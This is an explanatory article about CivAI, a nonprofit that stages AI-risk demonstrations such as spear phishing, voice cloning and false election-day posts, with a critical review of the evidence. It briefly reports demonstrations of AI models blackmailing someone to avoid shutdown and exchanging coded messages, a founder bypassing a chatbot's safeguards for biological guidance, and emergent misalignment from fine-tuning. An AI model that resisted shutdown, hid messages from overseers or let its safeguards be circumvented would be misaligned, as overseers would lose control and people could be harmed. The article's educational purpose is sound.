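# CivAI: live demonstrations of AI capabilities and risks for policymakers and the public

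## How CivAI was founded, who pays for it and what it set out to do

CivAI, formally the Civic AI Security Program, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that builds interactive software to show people what artificial intelligence can do and how someone could use it against them. Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, founded it in 2023. Its staff present these demonstrations at briefings for invited groups, such as legislative aides, government agencies and charities, and put versions of many online for anyone to try. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings, on subjects including deepfakes, fraud against the elderly and biological risks.

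Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images, audio or video and produces new material of these kinds on request. The best-known example is the chatbot ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in late 2022. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Voice cloning does this for speech by using a recording of a person talking to produce new sentences in the same voice.

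Phishing is older than any of these. The attacker sends a message that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a colleague, hoping the recipient will hand over money, a password or access to a system. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, using details from their job or life. Tailoring a message used to take time and some writing skill, but generative AI reduces the need for both.

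### Two engineers from a real estate software company

Hansen and Hiregowdara met at Qualia, a real estate software company that Hansen had co-founded and where Hiregowdara worked in engineering and product management. Hansen recalled in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* (May 2025) that both had long expected AI to matter a great deal. ChatGPT changed their view of how soon that would happen. Hansen called it a wake-up call and concluded that the consequences would show up "in the next couple of years".

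The founders came from commercial software, and CivAI resembles a small software firm more than a think tank. It builds a product, shows it to people and revises it. Its first aim was narrower than its present one. *AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2024), which announced that CivAI had joined a US government group working on AI measurement and standards as a founding member, gave its mission as equipping state and local governments to protect themselves and their constituents against AI security risks. That mission fits the word "security" in the organisation's name. CivAI now describes its aim as educating the general public and no longer singles out state and local governments.

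Hiregowdara is now chief executive. On 2 December 2026, CivAI's website listed two other leaders: Elliot Lewis, the chief of staff, who came from venture capital and journalism, and Andrew Yoon, the head of research, who was an early engineer at the technology companies Toast and Highbeam. Hansen was not listed. In 2024 Hansen was CivAI's president, working 40 hours a week without pay, and signed its tax return in that role in April 2025. It is unclear whether Hansen has left, because the website does not explain the absence and a list of managers need not include every board member.

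In October 2026 CivAI advertised for an engineer, a product designer, a programme manager, a policy director and a policy analyst. The two policy roles fit its recent turn towards arguing for policies of its own.

### The accounts

CivAI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, according to its *Contact Us* page. Under US tax law, this means donors can deduct their gifts, but the organisation must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. Most such charities above a modest size must also file a public annual return, Form 990. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has CivAI's for 2024, which includes some figures for the year before.

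| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $36,000 | $976,565 |
| Spending | none | $406,955 |
| Assets at year end | $36,000 | $608,293 |
| Paid staff | none, since there was no spending | 2 |

CivAI reported no spending in its first calendar year. The founders presumably worked unpaid and covered small costs themselves. In 2024, donations rose to $993,598. Total revenue was slightly lower because the return subtracts $22,788 as the cost of goods. CivAI spent well under half of what it took in and finished the year with net assets of $603,067, enough to run for nearly 18 months at that year's rate of spending.

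CivAI spent $243,333, about 60% of its total spending, on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. Hiregowdara received roughly $162,000 of that, including benefits. Another $92,875 paid for outside services that the return does not itemise. CivAI spent only $6,715 on information technology, which is very little for an organisation whose whole product is AI software. Some fees for using AI models may be recorded under another heading, but the figure is consistent with CivAI's message that the capabilities it demonstrates are cheap and available to most people. CivAI reported no lobbying in 2024.

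These figures are CivAI's own, and no outside accountant audited or reviewed them, which is common for a charity this small. Charity Navigator, the best-known American charity rater, gives no score on its *CIVIC AI SECURITY PROGRAM INC* page because it has not received the data it needs. The board had three voting members in 2024, and CivAI classed all three as independent.

### Who gives the money

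CivAI gives its briefings for free, and its 2024 tax return shows no income from service fees, so donors cover the whole cost. It gave more than 60 presentations in 2024. Dividing the year's entire budget among them gives an average of less than $6,800 each, but the actual cost was lower because the budget also paid for the demonstrations on the public website.

Legislative offices can easily accept CivAI's briefings because they are free. But this also means CivAI can't judge whether the offices find the briefings worthwhile by whether they pay to renew, as a firm that sells training can. Its income depends on people who mostly don't attend the briefings.

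The names of CivAI's 2024 donors are not public, because the law lets charities like CivAI withhold them and the public copy of its return does so. To show that they have broad support, however, charities must report the portion of each private donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support, which for CivAI was about $20,700. Those portions came to $388,184, so large private donors supplied at least 38% of everything CivAI had received since its founding. The rest could have come from many small donors or from a few grant-making charities, since the calculation leaves out money from other publicly supported charities.

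CivAI's only publicly known large backer is Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the internet-calling service Skype. He has financed the fund's grants, which total about $152 million since 2019, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. The fund supports work to reduce global catastrophic risks and strengthen humanity's long-term resilience. In 2025, about $29 million of its $34.33 million in funding went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

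The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $600,000 for CivAI in that round as general support, which CivAI may spend as it likes. Twelve evaluators, in three panels, each specified how much good additional money would do for every applicant as its grant grew. Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator. Software used these judgements to calculate grant amounts, which Tallinn could then adjust.

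Support for CivAI varied widely among the fund's evaluators. The three on the Freedom Track accounted for $391,000, the six on the Main Track for $114,000 and the three on the Fairness Track for $5,000. A simulated evaluator, built from the average of all twelve, added $91,000. The $600,000 is a recommendation, and the fund warns that, for practical reasons, some recommendations never become grants. If Tallinn paid the full amount, CivAI would receive almost one and a half times what it spent in 2024.

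The Survival and Flourishing Fund modelled how it would have distributed a larger budget in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of suggestions for other donors. CivAI would have received another $90,000 if the fund had an extra $5 million to give away, and another $410,000 if it had an extra $15 million. Nobody has announced a gift based on these suggestions.

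Donations from Tallinn do not seem to explain the jump in 2024. CivAI is not listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which includes most, but not necessarily all, of that year's recommendations. It is also not among the 2024 grants on the fund's *Initiative Committee* page, which covers money that Tallinn and a few advisers give out without applications. The fund planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, and any award to CivAI in that round would add to the sums given here. The public can also donate through the site Every.org, though its *CivAI* page shows a single donor and no amount.

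A fund that exists to reduce catastrophic risk has an obvious interest in officials taking AI's dangers seriously, though none of this shows that donors shape CivAI's demonstrations. A legislator at a free briefing may reasonably want to know who paid for it, but the public record does not show who paid in 2024, when CivAI did most of its election work.

### From a demonstration to a better decision

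CivAI's theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to the results it wants, has four steps. They are scattered over its web pages and its founders' interviews. CivAI holds that policymakers have an outdated picture of AI, that papers and reports do not correct it, that experiencing the technology first-hand does, and that people who have experienced it then make better decisions.

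The claim that policymakers' understanding of AI is out of date is plausible. Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that the aim was for them to base their decisions on the technology as it is now, not on "some outdated impression of it". AI systems change within months, while some state legislatures hold a regular session only every other year. Anyone could test the claim by asking a sample of legislators what current systems can do and checking their answers. Accurate knowledge of AI also goes out of date, as do demonstrations of it, so they would have to repeat the survey often.

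CivAI offers its software "instead of research papers and abstract discussion" but doesn't elaborate. Its whole approach depends on demonstrations working better than written reports. If a clear four-page memo corrected a legislator's misconceptions just as well, there would be little reason to pay engineers to build anything. This assumption could also be tested by giving half of a group the memo and the other half the demonstration, then comparing what they know a month later.

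The same experiment would show whether first-hand experience works. CivAI speaks of giving people a "gut-level understanding", and it tries to do this by making the viewer the target where it can. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, who has used CivAI's software to train election officials, told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." That is a trainer's impression, and it doesn't specify what changes. A person can become more alarmed without getting better at judging which attacks are likely, so an experiment would have to measure alarm and accuracy separately.

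The last step mixes fact with values. One could check whether officials act differently after a briefing by looking at their offices' payment procedures, their training budgets or the bills they sponsor, but whether they act better depends on what one wants from them. CivAI hopes for a world that "holds AI developers responsible for the externalities they are producing" (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) and that also finds uses of AI that transform lives for the better. But a legislator could understand voice cloning perfectly after a briefing and decide that the answer is to prosecute fraudsters and leave developers alone. The case for developer liability requires a political argument beyond an understanding of the technology. In 2025 the founders were still telling Pluribus News that they did not pitch lawmakers on specific policies.

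CivAI's boldest claim is that its demonstrations are a new kind of evidence, "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". This is nearly right for the narrow claim that something is possible, because a single success is enough to prove it. Someone who supplies a LinkedIn profile and gets back a convincing phishing email addressed to its owner can hardly deny that software can write one.

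Most of a legislator's decisions, though, depend on quantities such as how often criminals do this, how many people fall for it, and how much harm a given law would prevent. Even a vivid demonstration provides no information about these. The presenter also picks what to show, and the audience does not see the attempts that failed in rehearsal. Letting the audience choose the inputs helps with this last problem because it makes a demonstration much harder to rig. How well "incontrovertible" describes a demonstration therefore depends on how much of it the viewer controls.

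## 2024: demonstrations of phishing, voice cloning and election deception

CivAI's main demonstration in 2024 was a staged attack on a real person, who watched the software build the attack. In February, Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter at the financial news site TheStreet, was the target during a call with the founders. He described the demonstration in an article that the Hermiston Herald carried as *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024).

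### A reporter as the target

The founders used only material anyone could find online: Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile, the five-year-old photo on it and a 2022 YouTube video in which he interviewed a band. Hansen pasted the profile's address into the software and chose a subpoena about a colleague as the topic. About 30 seconds later, the software had written a 300-word email in fluent legalese that served Krietzberg with a subpoena in an invented case implicating a real co-worker from his LinkedIn network.

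The email's signature included a link to what looked like the sender's LinkedIn profile. The link led to a fake LinkedIn site designed to collect usernames and passwords, so it would catch a careful recipient who wanted to check who had sent the email. Hansen pointed out that many people reuse passwords, so one stolen login can open other accounts.

The software then used the one photo to generate images of Krietzberg playing the piano, receiving a diploma and wearing a suit, followed by images of him behind bars in an orange jumpsuit, holding a gun and kicking a cat. The voice component used the YouTube video to produce, in about a minute, a passable clone of his voice speaking words he had never said. Last, the software turned a four-word prompt into an article in the style of the New York Times about Krietzberg winning a triathlon, adding unrequested rumours of performance-enhancing drugs.

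CivAI had combined publicly available models behind a single interface. "We haven't trained any models," Hiregowdara said. Hansen gave much the same demonstration to Texas legislators two months later, using ChatGPT for text, the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures and the speech service ElevenLabs for voices, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report* (2024).

The founders told Krietzberg that AI gives criminals speed, scale and specificity, and reduces the skill they need. The session directly supports the claims about speed and specificity. The claim about scale is a reasonable inference from how little each message costs. Krietzberg thought the images and the article were unconvincing when examined a little more closely, but noted that people on social media don't always look closely.

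Krietzberg, who had covered AI for months, wrote that none of the information was new to him, but the session still left him frightened for his younger cousins.

### The Deepfake Sandbox and the false election-day posts

A call with the founders reaches a handful of people at most, but anyone can use the Deepfake Sandbox, a free web page CivAI released on 23 July 2024 that lets users make a fake photo of themselves in seconds. The photo attracts visitors to the educational material that follows. CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* describes sections on the social effects of deepfakes, other recent advances such as AI that can interpret a brain scan, and a timeline of risks that society may face. "AI is going to hit society like a truck," Hansen said in the launch release, published by SystemTek as *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities* (2024).

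The public version makes only images. Public officials could request access to a wider set of tools that also cloned voices, wrote fake news stories and produced messages saying that a polling place or time had changed, according to Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI*. Restricting access presumably limits abuse, because the demonstration software can itself clone voices.

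A writer for Governing tried the wider set of demonstrations and got a fake New York Times story about a scandal involving him. Hansen had typed the prompt in Russian, and the story came out in perfect English. He told the Texas legislators that a shortage of fluent English speakers had held back hostile states but no longer would. Noah Praetz, a former election administrator who founded the consultancy The Elections Group, worried about false claims in languages other than English. Americans speak more than 350 languages, and election offices can't monitor all of them.

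CivAI also built a demonstration about voter turnout. The user picks a false scenario and a city, and the software writes a tweet for that city. The tweet might report violence at a polling station or announce that the race is already over. When Hansen showed the idea to Scripps News in August 2024, correspondent Liz Landers named Tallahassee, Florida, as her hometown. Hansen then produced a false report of a shooter near the city's polling places. The report seemed to come from a real local outlet's Twitter account and told residents that voting would take place the following day.

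CivAI's *Voter Turnout Manipulation Using AI* argues that turnout is easier to attack than opinion, because voters in a polarised country are very reluctant to change whom they support but can still be tricked into staying at home. The argument is broadly sound. Unlike a lie about a candidate, a lie about a polling place doesn't have to overcome long-held loyalties, so supporters of either party might believe it, and it only has to last until the polls close. The attacker can also target towns that favour the other side.

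Such an attack matters most where the margin is small. In Good Morning America's *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*, Hansen said the main targets would be in swing states. Kathy Boockvar, Pennsylvania's secretary of state during the 2020 election, told Governing she was most worried about direct interference with the time, place and manner of voting.

Twenty states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, but almost all of them protected candidates and campaigns without covering lies about the voting process, according to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*. California's law covered both, but a federal judge put it on hold over free-speech concerns.

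The demonstration's weak point is that it puts a real news outlet's name on a tweet without showing how anyone would come to see it. CivAI estimates that such a tweet might once have taken ten minutes to research and write, and that AI does it in a fraction of a second for under one cent. Writing versions for a thousand towns would have taken one person about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, which a foreign intelligence service could always have done. Such a service lacks an account that people in each town read and trust, and enough time before the election office or the real outlet issues a denial.

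### Arizona, Washington State, Texas and the federal consortium

Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, was already training officials on deepfakes before CivAI took part. His office ran tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a simulated crisis. The first lasted two days and was open to all 15 counties, according to the office's announcement, *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop*.

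CivAI joined an exercise for journalists on 9 May 2024. Jerod MacDonald-Evoy, who played an official in the fictional Citrus County, describes it in *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (2024). Before the game began, Hiregowdara used the public LinkedIn page of Hank Stephenson, a local reporter in the room, to produce a fake story accusing Stephenson of fraud and a fake picture, with a New York Times watermark, of him in an orange jumpsuit.

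Each team then had $30,000 to spend on protections while problems arrived every few minutes. One was a voicemail in the voice of Fontes's deputy assistant, following up on an email that asked for a username and password. The Citrus County team thought the voice sounded off and phoned the deputy assistant to check. Calling to check works however good the fake is, and may be the most useful lesson of such an exercise. Praetz told Governing that in similar exercises participants started asking whether a voice was real only after trainers had fooled them a couple of times.

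Michael Moore, Fontes's security chief, recalled in The Cipher Brief's *How 2024 battleground states are preparing for AI election threats* (2024) that the audiences had not understood how easily anyone could make such material. Moore told Pluribus News that he had also given CivAI's demonstration to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties and in three or four other secretary of state offices. This is a cheap way for a small charity to reach people, and local officials may trust a colleague more than a CivAI presenter from Berkeley. Moore was still preparing officials in October 2025, when he warned in Arizona Capitol Times' *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025) that "You can make this of anyone."

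Fontes was more measured, telling MacDonald-Evoy after the May exercise that the press and election officials should avoid overreacting and letting AI "dominate the narrative". His staff were concentrating on the basics of running an election. Many of the problems in the exercise, such as staff departures, protests and armed poll watchers, did not require AI.

On 24 April, two weeks before the Arizona exercise, both founders appeared before Washington State's Public Disclosure Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance rules. Dylan Jefferies reported in *Washington State Public Disclosure Commission discusses AI, money in politics* that within minutes Hansen had faked a picture of Governor Jay Inslee on his way into jail, a clip of Inslee's voice and a New York Times article about his "crimes", and then translated the article into Russian in seconds.

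A month later the commission approved rules on deepfakes in political advertising, but the demonstration probably had little influence on the decision. A 2023 law already required the rules, as the commission explained in *Public Disclosure Commission approves rules for deepfakes in political ads* (2024). The commissioners also discussed a draft at the April meeting before CivAI presented (Washington State Public Disclosure Commission, *Minutes*, 2024).

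Hansen testified for CivAI before the Texas House select committee on artificial intelligence on 29 April. CivAI's *Press* page lists this as testimony to the state Senate, but Pluribus News reports that it was to the House committee. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) for that committee includes Hansen, and the committee's report summarises his testimony over several pages. The legislature's list for a Senate hearing on AI that August includes no one from CivAI.

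Hansen used the LinkedIn page of the committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione, to write a phishing email. He then argued that online fraudsters are running a small business, so the state should raise their costs even where it can't stop them. A watermark on AI images, for instance, can be defeated but makes a deepfake slower and more expensive to produce. The committee's report attributes eight recommendations to him, including a ban on non-consensual deepfakes, stricter liability and labels for AI content on social media. He preferred civil lawsuits to criminal penalties.

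This is hard to reconcile with the founders' statement a year later that they did not pitch specific policies to lawmakers. Part of the explanation may be that Hansen was answering members' questions. The committee also used a language model to summarise the hearing and pick out recommendations, and human editors checked the result, so the list may make his advice look more like a policy programme than it did at the hearing.

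In February 2024, CivAI joined a consortium that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assembled around the new US AI Safety Institute. CivAI contributed the GenAI Toolkit, a set of steps for state and local agencies to apply NIST's guidance on AI risk. Membership was not much of a distinction, since the list that NIST (2024) published also includes Bank of America, BP and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. CivAI is missing from a later NIST list, and neither organisation has explained why. NIST has since renamed the consortium and shifted its focus to AI measurement, innovation and adoption, as MeriTalk's *NIST renames AI consortium, seeks new members* reported.

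### What AI deception did in the 2024 elections

Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, a robocall in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. CivAI says 25,000 people received it. The call closely matched CivAI's warning, and CivAI later demonstrated the same tactic of using a cloned voice to discourage voting.

It also shows how hard it is to establish harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that the call worked only on someone who believed that the president had personally phoned to ask them not to vote. The call was a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. Existing robocall rules applied anyway, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million.

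Their wider review covered all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. Half of them, 39, involved no intent to deceive. For example, one American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to read out his typed messages. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the US election.

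Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and crude fakes are enough to satisfy them, so more and better fakes change little. This is a strong objection to fears about persuasion but a weaker one to CivAI's argument about turnout, because people of any political outlook can believe that a polling station has closed. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that AI makes lies easier to produce but no easier to distribute applies to both persuasion and turnout.

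The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a larger set of incidents. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, and 80% of those countries had at least one. Political candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents, and foreign actors produced a fifth. The source of another 46% was unknown.

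The panel built its database from media reports, so its most alarming figure, that 69% of incidents had a harmful role, is based on how those reports portrayed the incidents. It does not measure votes lost or people deceived, and the IPIE (2025) acknowledged that the effect on particular elections remains difficult to measure. The average of about four reported incidents per country is also low, though journalists will have missed many that circulated in private messages.

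Other assessments mostly agree that the worst predictions did not come true. The Atlantic Council (2024) observed shortly before the US vote that people treated most deepfakes more like memes than evidence, and cited Microsoft's finding that many influence operations had gone back to simpler tricks. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* also accepted that the worst predictions had failed, but objected to the confidence of writers such as Kapoor and Narayanan because "too little data is available to draw concrete conclusions".

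CivAI concedes most of this. It writes that the AI manipulation seen in 2024 "probably didn't have much effect on the outcome" and presents those cases as a preview of later elections. Its demonstrations accurately showed what the tools could do, but a legislator who took them as a forecast for that November would have overestimated AI's effect on the election.

### The 2026 midterms and the case about pollution

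By the midterm elections of November 2026, American campaigns contained far more AI material, much of it produced by the campaigns themselves. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated content, most of them without a disclosure to voters. Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reported that spending on AI-generated ads had passed $137 million by mid-October and that Republican campaigns were responsible for the vast majority of the ads.

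Fontes became a target outside the training when Arizona state senator Mark Finchem posted two AI pictures of him in the spring, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026).

These uses differ from the ones CivAI rehearsed with officials, in which a hidden attacker impersonates a trusted source, often to keep people from voting. The ads had sponsors and tried to change opinions, which CivAI regards as the harder task. The October figures measure output and spending, so they don't show whether any ad changed a vote.

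*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) describes a covert Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets around the world. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, also tested popular chatbots. These consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own.

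CivAI argues that the mild record of 2024 understates the harm from deepfakes, because together they can make it harder for voters to learn what is true even if no single fake swings an election. In comments to the New York Times in June 2025, it warned of AI's "pollution of the information ecosystem". In 2026 it told the newspaper that AI influencers, such as the hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars then appearing on social media, flood political discourse. *Safeguarding Democracy*, from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, offers some evidence for this view. It found pollution of the information environment to be a central problem in all seven of the 2024 elections it studied.

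The reply is plausible, and the Iranian stories and the unlabelled ads fit it. But it is a different claim from the one the turnout demonstration illustrates, and much harder to check. Because most of the pollution would never enter a database, a short list of known deepfakes can't refute the claim, and CivAI can't establish it by adding more examples. Testing it would take repeated surveys comparing whether voters in places with more and less AI-generated material know basic facts, such as when and where to vote.

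## 2025 and 2026: from state capitols to Congress, and from teaching to taking positions

In May 2025 CivAI briefed California legislative staff in Sacramento. Pluribus News reported that the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California sponsored the event. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat and technology entrepreneur on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, agreed to be the target of the demonstration. CivAI cloned his voice and image, and he called the copies "strikingly accurate". As in its 2024 demonstrations, CivAI also showed phishing emails, compromising deepfakes, scandalous news stories and false reports of polling stations closing because of threats.

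The politics of AI had changed more than the demonstration. California's governor had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI the year before, and the legislature was considering dozens more AI bills. The Trump administration, congressional Republicans and technology investors warned that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and help China. While CivAI was teaching state legislators about AI, the US House was considering a tax bill that would have stopped states from regulating it for ten years.

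By then CivAI had also presented to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a multistate group of legislators studying AI regulation, police officials from the Washington, D.C., area, and AARP, which represents older Americans. The AI Action Summit in Paris had featured CivAI's demonstration that February.

The figure of "100+ briefings" is CivAI's own count. CivAI (2025) used it in an August 2025 newsletter and still had it on its website in December 2026, so the figure doesn't show how active the organisation was in between.

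### From what people do with AI to what AI does

CivAI's early demonstrations were about people misusing AI, but many later ones are about how AI systems behave. By June 2026 CivAI had published demonstrations of AI models blackmailing someone to avoid shutdown and of models exchanging coded messages. It had also written articles with the National League of Cities, the National Center for State Courts and the Global Cyber Alliance.

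The biological-risk demonstration is still about misuse, but CivAI shows it only in private to avoid inspiring anyone. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) describes Hansen showing it to a reporter. Hansen bypassed a commercial chatbot's safeguards and had it turn published research on a dangerous virus into guidance for a non-expert.

Hansen argues that much of the relevant information is already in scientific journals, but that finding, understanding and combining it used to take training. He thinks AI lets many more people do this, including those who don't read the language of the papers. He considers it less likely that someone will use AI to design a new pathogen, and he accepts that laboratory equipment and rare materials are still hard to get.

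CivAI estimates that 30,000 people worldwide could have recreated such a virus in 2022 and 200,000 could in 2025, and it projects 1.5 million for 2028. The first increase is nearly sevenfold and the second is 7.5-fold, so the projection roughly continues the earlier trend. Gross reports no method for these numbers. They must depend heavily on how much laboratory skill CivAI assumes a person needs, and specialists disagree about how much is needed.

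Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere and many co-authors concluded in an earlier review that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk and that much of the research was speculative. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, by contrast, finds that AI makes the necessary information easier to obtain, and that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment is still an obstacle but a weakening one.

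Legislators would struggle to judge this demonstration because it takes a biologist to tell whether laboratory instructions would work, whereas anyone can tell whether a phishing email looks convincing. CivAI calls its demonstrations incontrovertible because users can try them, but it keeps this software private, with good reason, so the audience has to trust the presenter.

### The voice game

In August 2025 CivAI released *We Need to Talk*, a game that had taken six months to build. The player speaks aloud to an AI character and tries to change its mind. One storyline consists of painful personal conversations, such as a reunion with an estranged father. Another, The Orion Project, centers on a fictional company, BrainAI, that is about to create a superhuman AI. The characters laugh, cry, whisper and yell, and CivAI warns players that they may find this unsettling.

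Hansen said at the launch that CivAI wanted to overcome people's indifference to AI, according to Speech Technology's *CivAI Launches AI Voice Game to Demonstrate the Future of AI*. He thought ChatGPT's obvious mistakes led people to miss the larger change. The physicist Max Tegmark showed the game at a Vatican meeting that September.

In one episode the player talks to BrainAI's chief executive, who has realised that the new system might be dangerous. He is reluctant to pause development, though that seems the obvious choice, because he doesn't want to upset his board or fall behind competitors, and he wants to lead what he considers humanity's greatest achievement. CivAI uses the scene to argue that incentives can push people in such jobs towards decisions that are bad for everyone else.

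The game is good evidence that software can argue fluently and sound upset. But the plot is fiction. CivAI chose the incentives and, as it openly explains, made the characters act as if they had goals. A player who fails to persuade the chief executive learns how such a conversation might feel, but not how likely it is or what a real executive would do.

### Asking models for their opinions

CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a demonstration from January 2026, shows how 20 real models answer the same multiple-choice questions on subjects such as the death penalty and the 2024 presidential election. Visitors can compare the answers with their own and see how they change when a model plays a role, such as a judge or a religious leader.

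In the question that attracted attention, the model picks its favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four heads of AI companies: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. A reporter ran the test ten times for The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, and nearly every model picked Gandhi. Two models from Musk's company xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, picked Musk every time. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanation cited Musk's role in creating it.

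On its press page, CivAI summarises this as Grok models consistently preferring Musk. That is too broad, because the older Grok-3 chose Gandhi. The result may also be specific to Musk. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branking* reports that researchers found Grok's judgements on social and political issues similar to those of other leading models.

Ten identical answers to the same question show a repeatable difference between models, but not how strong the preference is or whether it would affect ordinary work, such as comparing Musk's products with a competitor's. Picking Gandhi also reveals very little when he is the only national hero on a list with four technology executives.

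Another question describes a corrupt government that peaceful protest has failed to remove. Most models chose to overthrow it and seize power themselves, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing. It explained that the options were too limited and that it could not endorse violence. Someone who saw only the recorded choice would take it for indifference. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini repeatedly refused to answer.

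CivAI argues that AI models' opinions matter because AI already helps make decisions about hiring, finance and healthcare. It cites research suggesting that models have their own value systems, but also notes that their answers change with the role they play. These points are in tension, because if telling a model to play a judge changes its answer, the quiz partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

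For elections, a more useful test is whether the models influence people. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes an early 2024 experiment that tested this. Conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them.

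### Turning an AI "evil"

By June 2026 CivAI was promoting a piece called "How to turn your AI evil" on its home page. The demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment*, is about fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on examples. Visitors first see OpenAI's GPT-4o learn to answer in alliteration, and they can easily guess what it will do next. They then see it learn from subtly wrong answers about health, maths and law, and have to guess how it will answer a harmless question about dinner guests.

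The retrained model answers like a cartoon villain, an effect that researchers discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. Others have produced it with different training material, including insecure computer code and extreme-sports advice, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The leading explanation is that training on the wrong answers teaches the model to play a malicious character, which it then does on every topic.

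This is one of CivAI's better demonstrations. Visitors guess the answer before they see it, so they find out whether their own understanding of AI was wrong, and published research supports the result. CivAI's conclusion that "AI safety is way behind" needs more support. CivAI points out that the effect had existed since at least 2023 and that students could have found it. One late discovery suggests that too few people were looking, but it is weak evidence about a whole field, and CivAI credits later research with real progress.

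### Surveillance on Capitol Hill

CivAI's demonstrations on Capitol Hill in 2026 showed lawmakers what AI can find out about ordinary Americans. Politico covered them on 1 September, under a headline about AI discovering in seconds whether someone owns a gun, goes to church or does yoga.

Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, make such searches possible. Location records from a phone, for instance, can show that its owner visits a church every Sunday. Brokers sold this kind of data long before the current AI boom, but a person had to go through it. AI can go through data on far more people at once.

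Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Congress in June that intelligence agencies buy location data from brokers and that AI drastically increases what they can do with the data they hold. Scott (2026) had objected in April, in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, that such purchases let the government obtain Americans' information without a warrant. He wanted Congress to end the practice before renewing Section 702, a law authorising foreign intelligence surveillance that also captures some Americans' communications.

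In a March letter, the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) wrote that a bill already before Congress, the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, could begin to update the law for current technology if Congress also regulated private data collection and data brokers. An earlier bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act of 2023, directly targeted government purchases of personal data.

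Surveillance suits CivAI's approach better than phishing does. Fraudsters ignore the law, so a legislator who understands phishing may still have no good way to stop it. Government agencies and registered companies mostly obey the law, and Congress can forbid a purchase. A member of Congress who sees AI assemble a profile of them can also check whether it is accurate. But the demonstration can't show how often agencies run such searches, or what investigators would lose if Congress banned the searches.

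### Taking positions

In 2024 CivAI generally favoured bipartisan regulation of AI but took no side on particular bills. In May 2025 its founders still said they offered lawmakers a "foundational education". That October, Hansen began arguing for policies in the national press.

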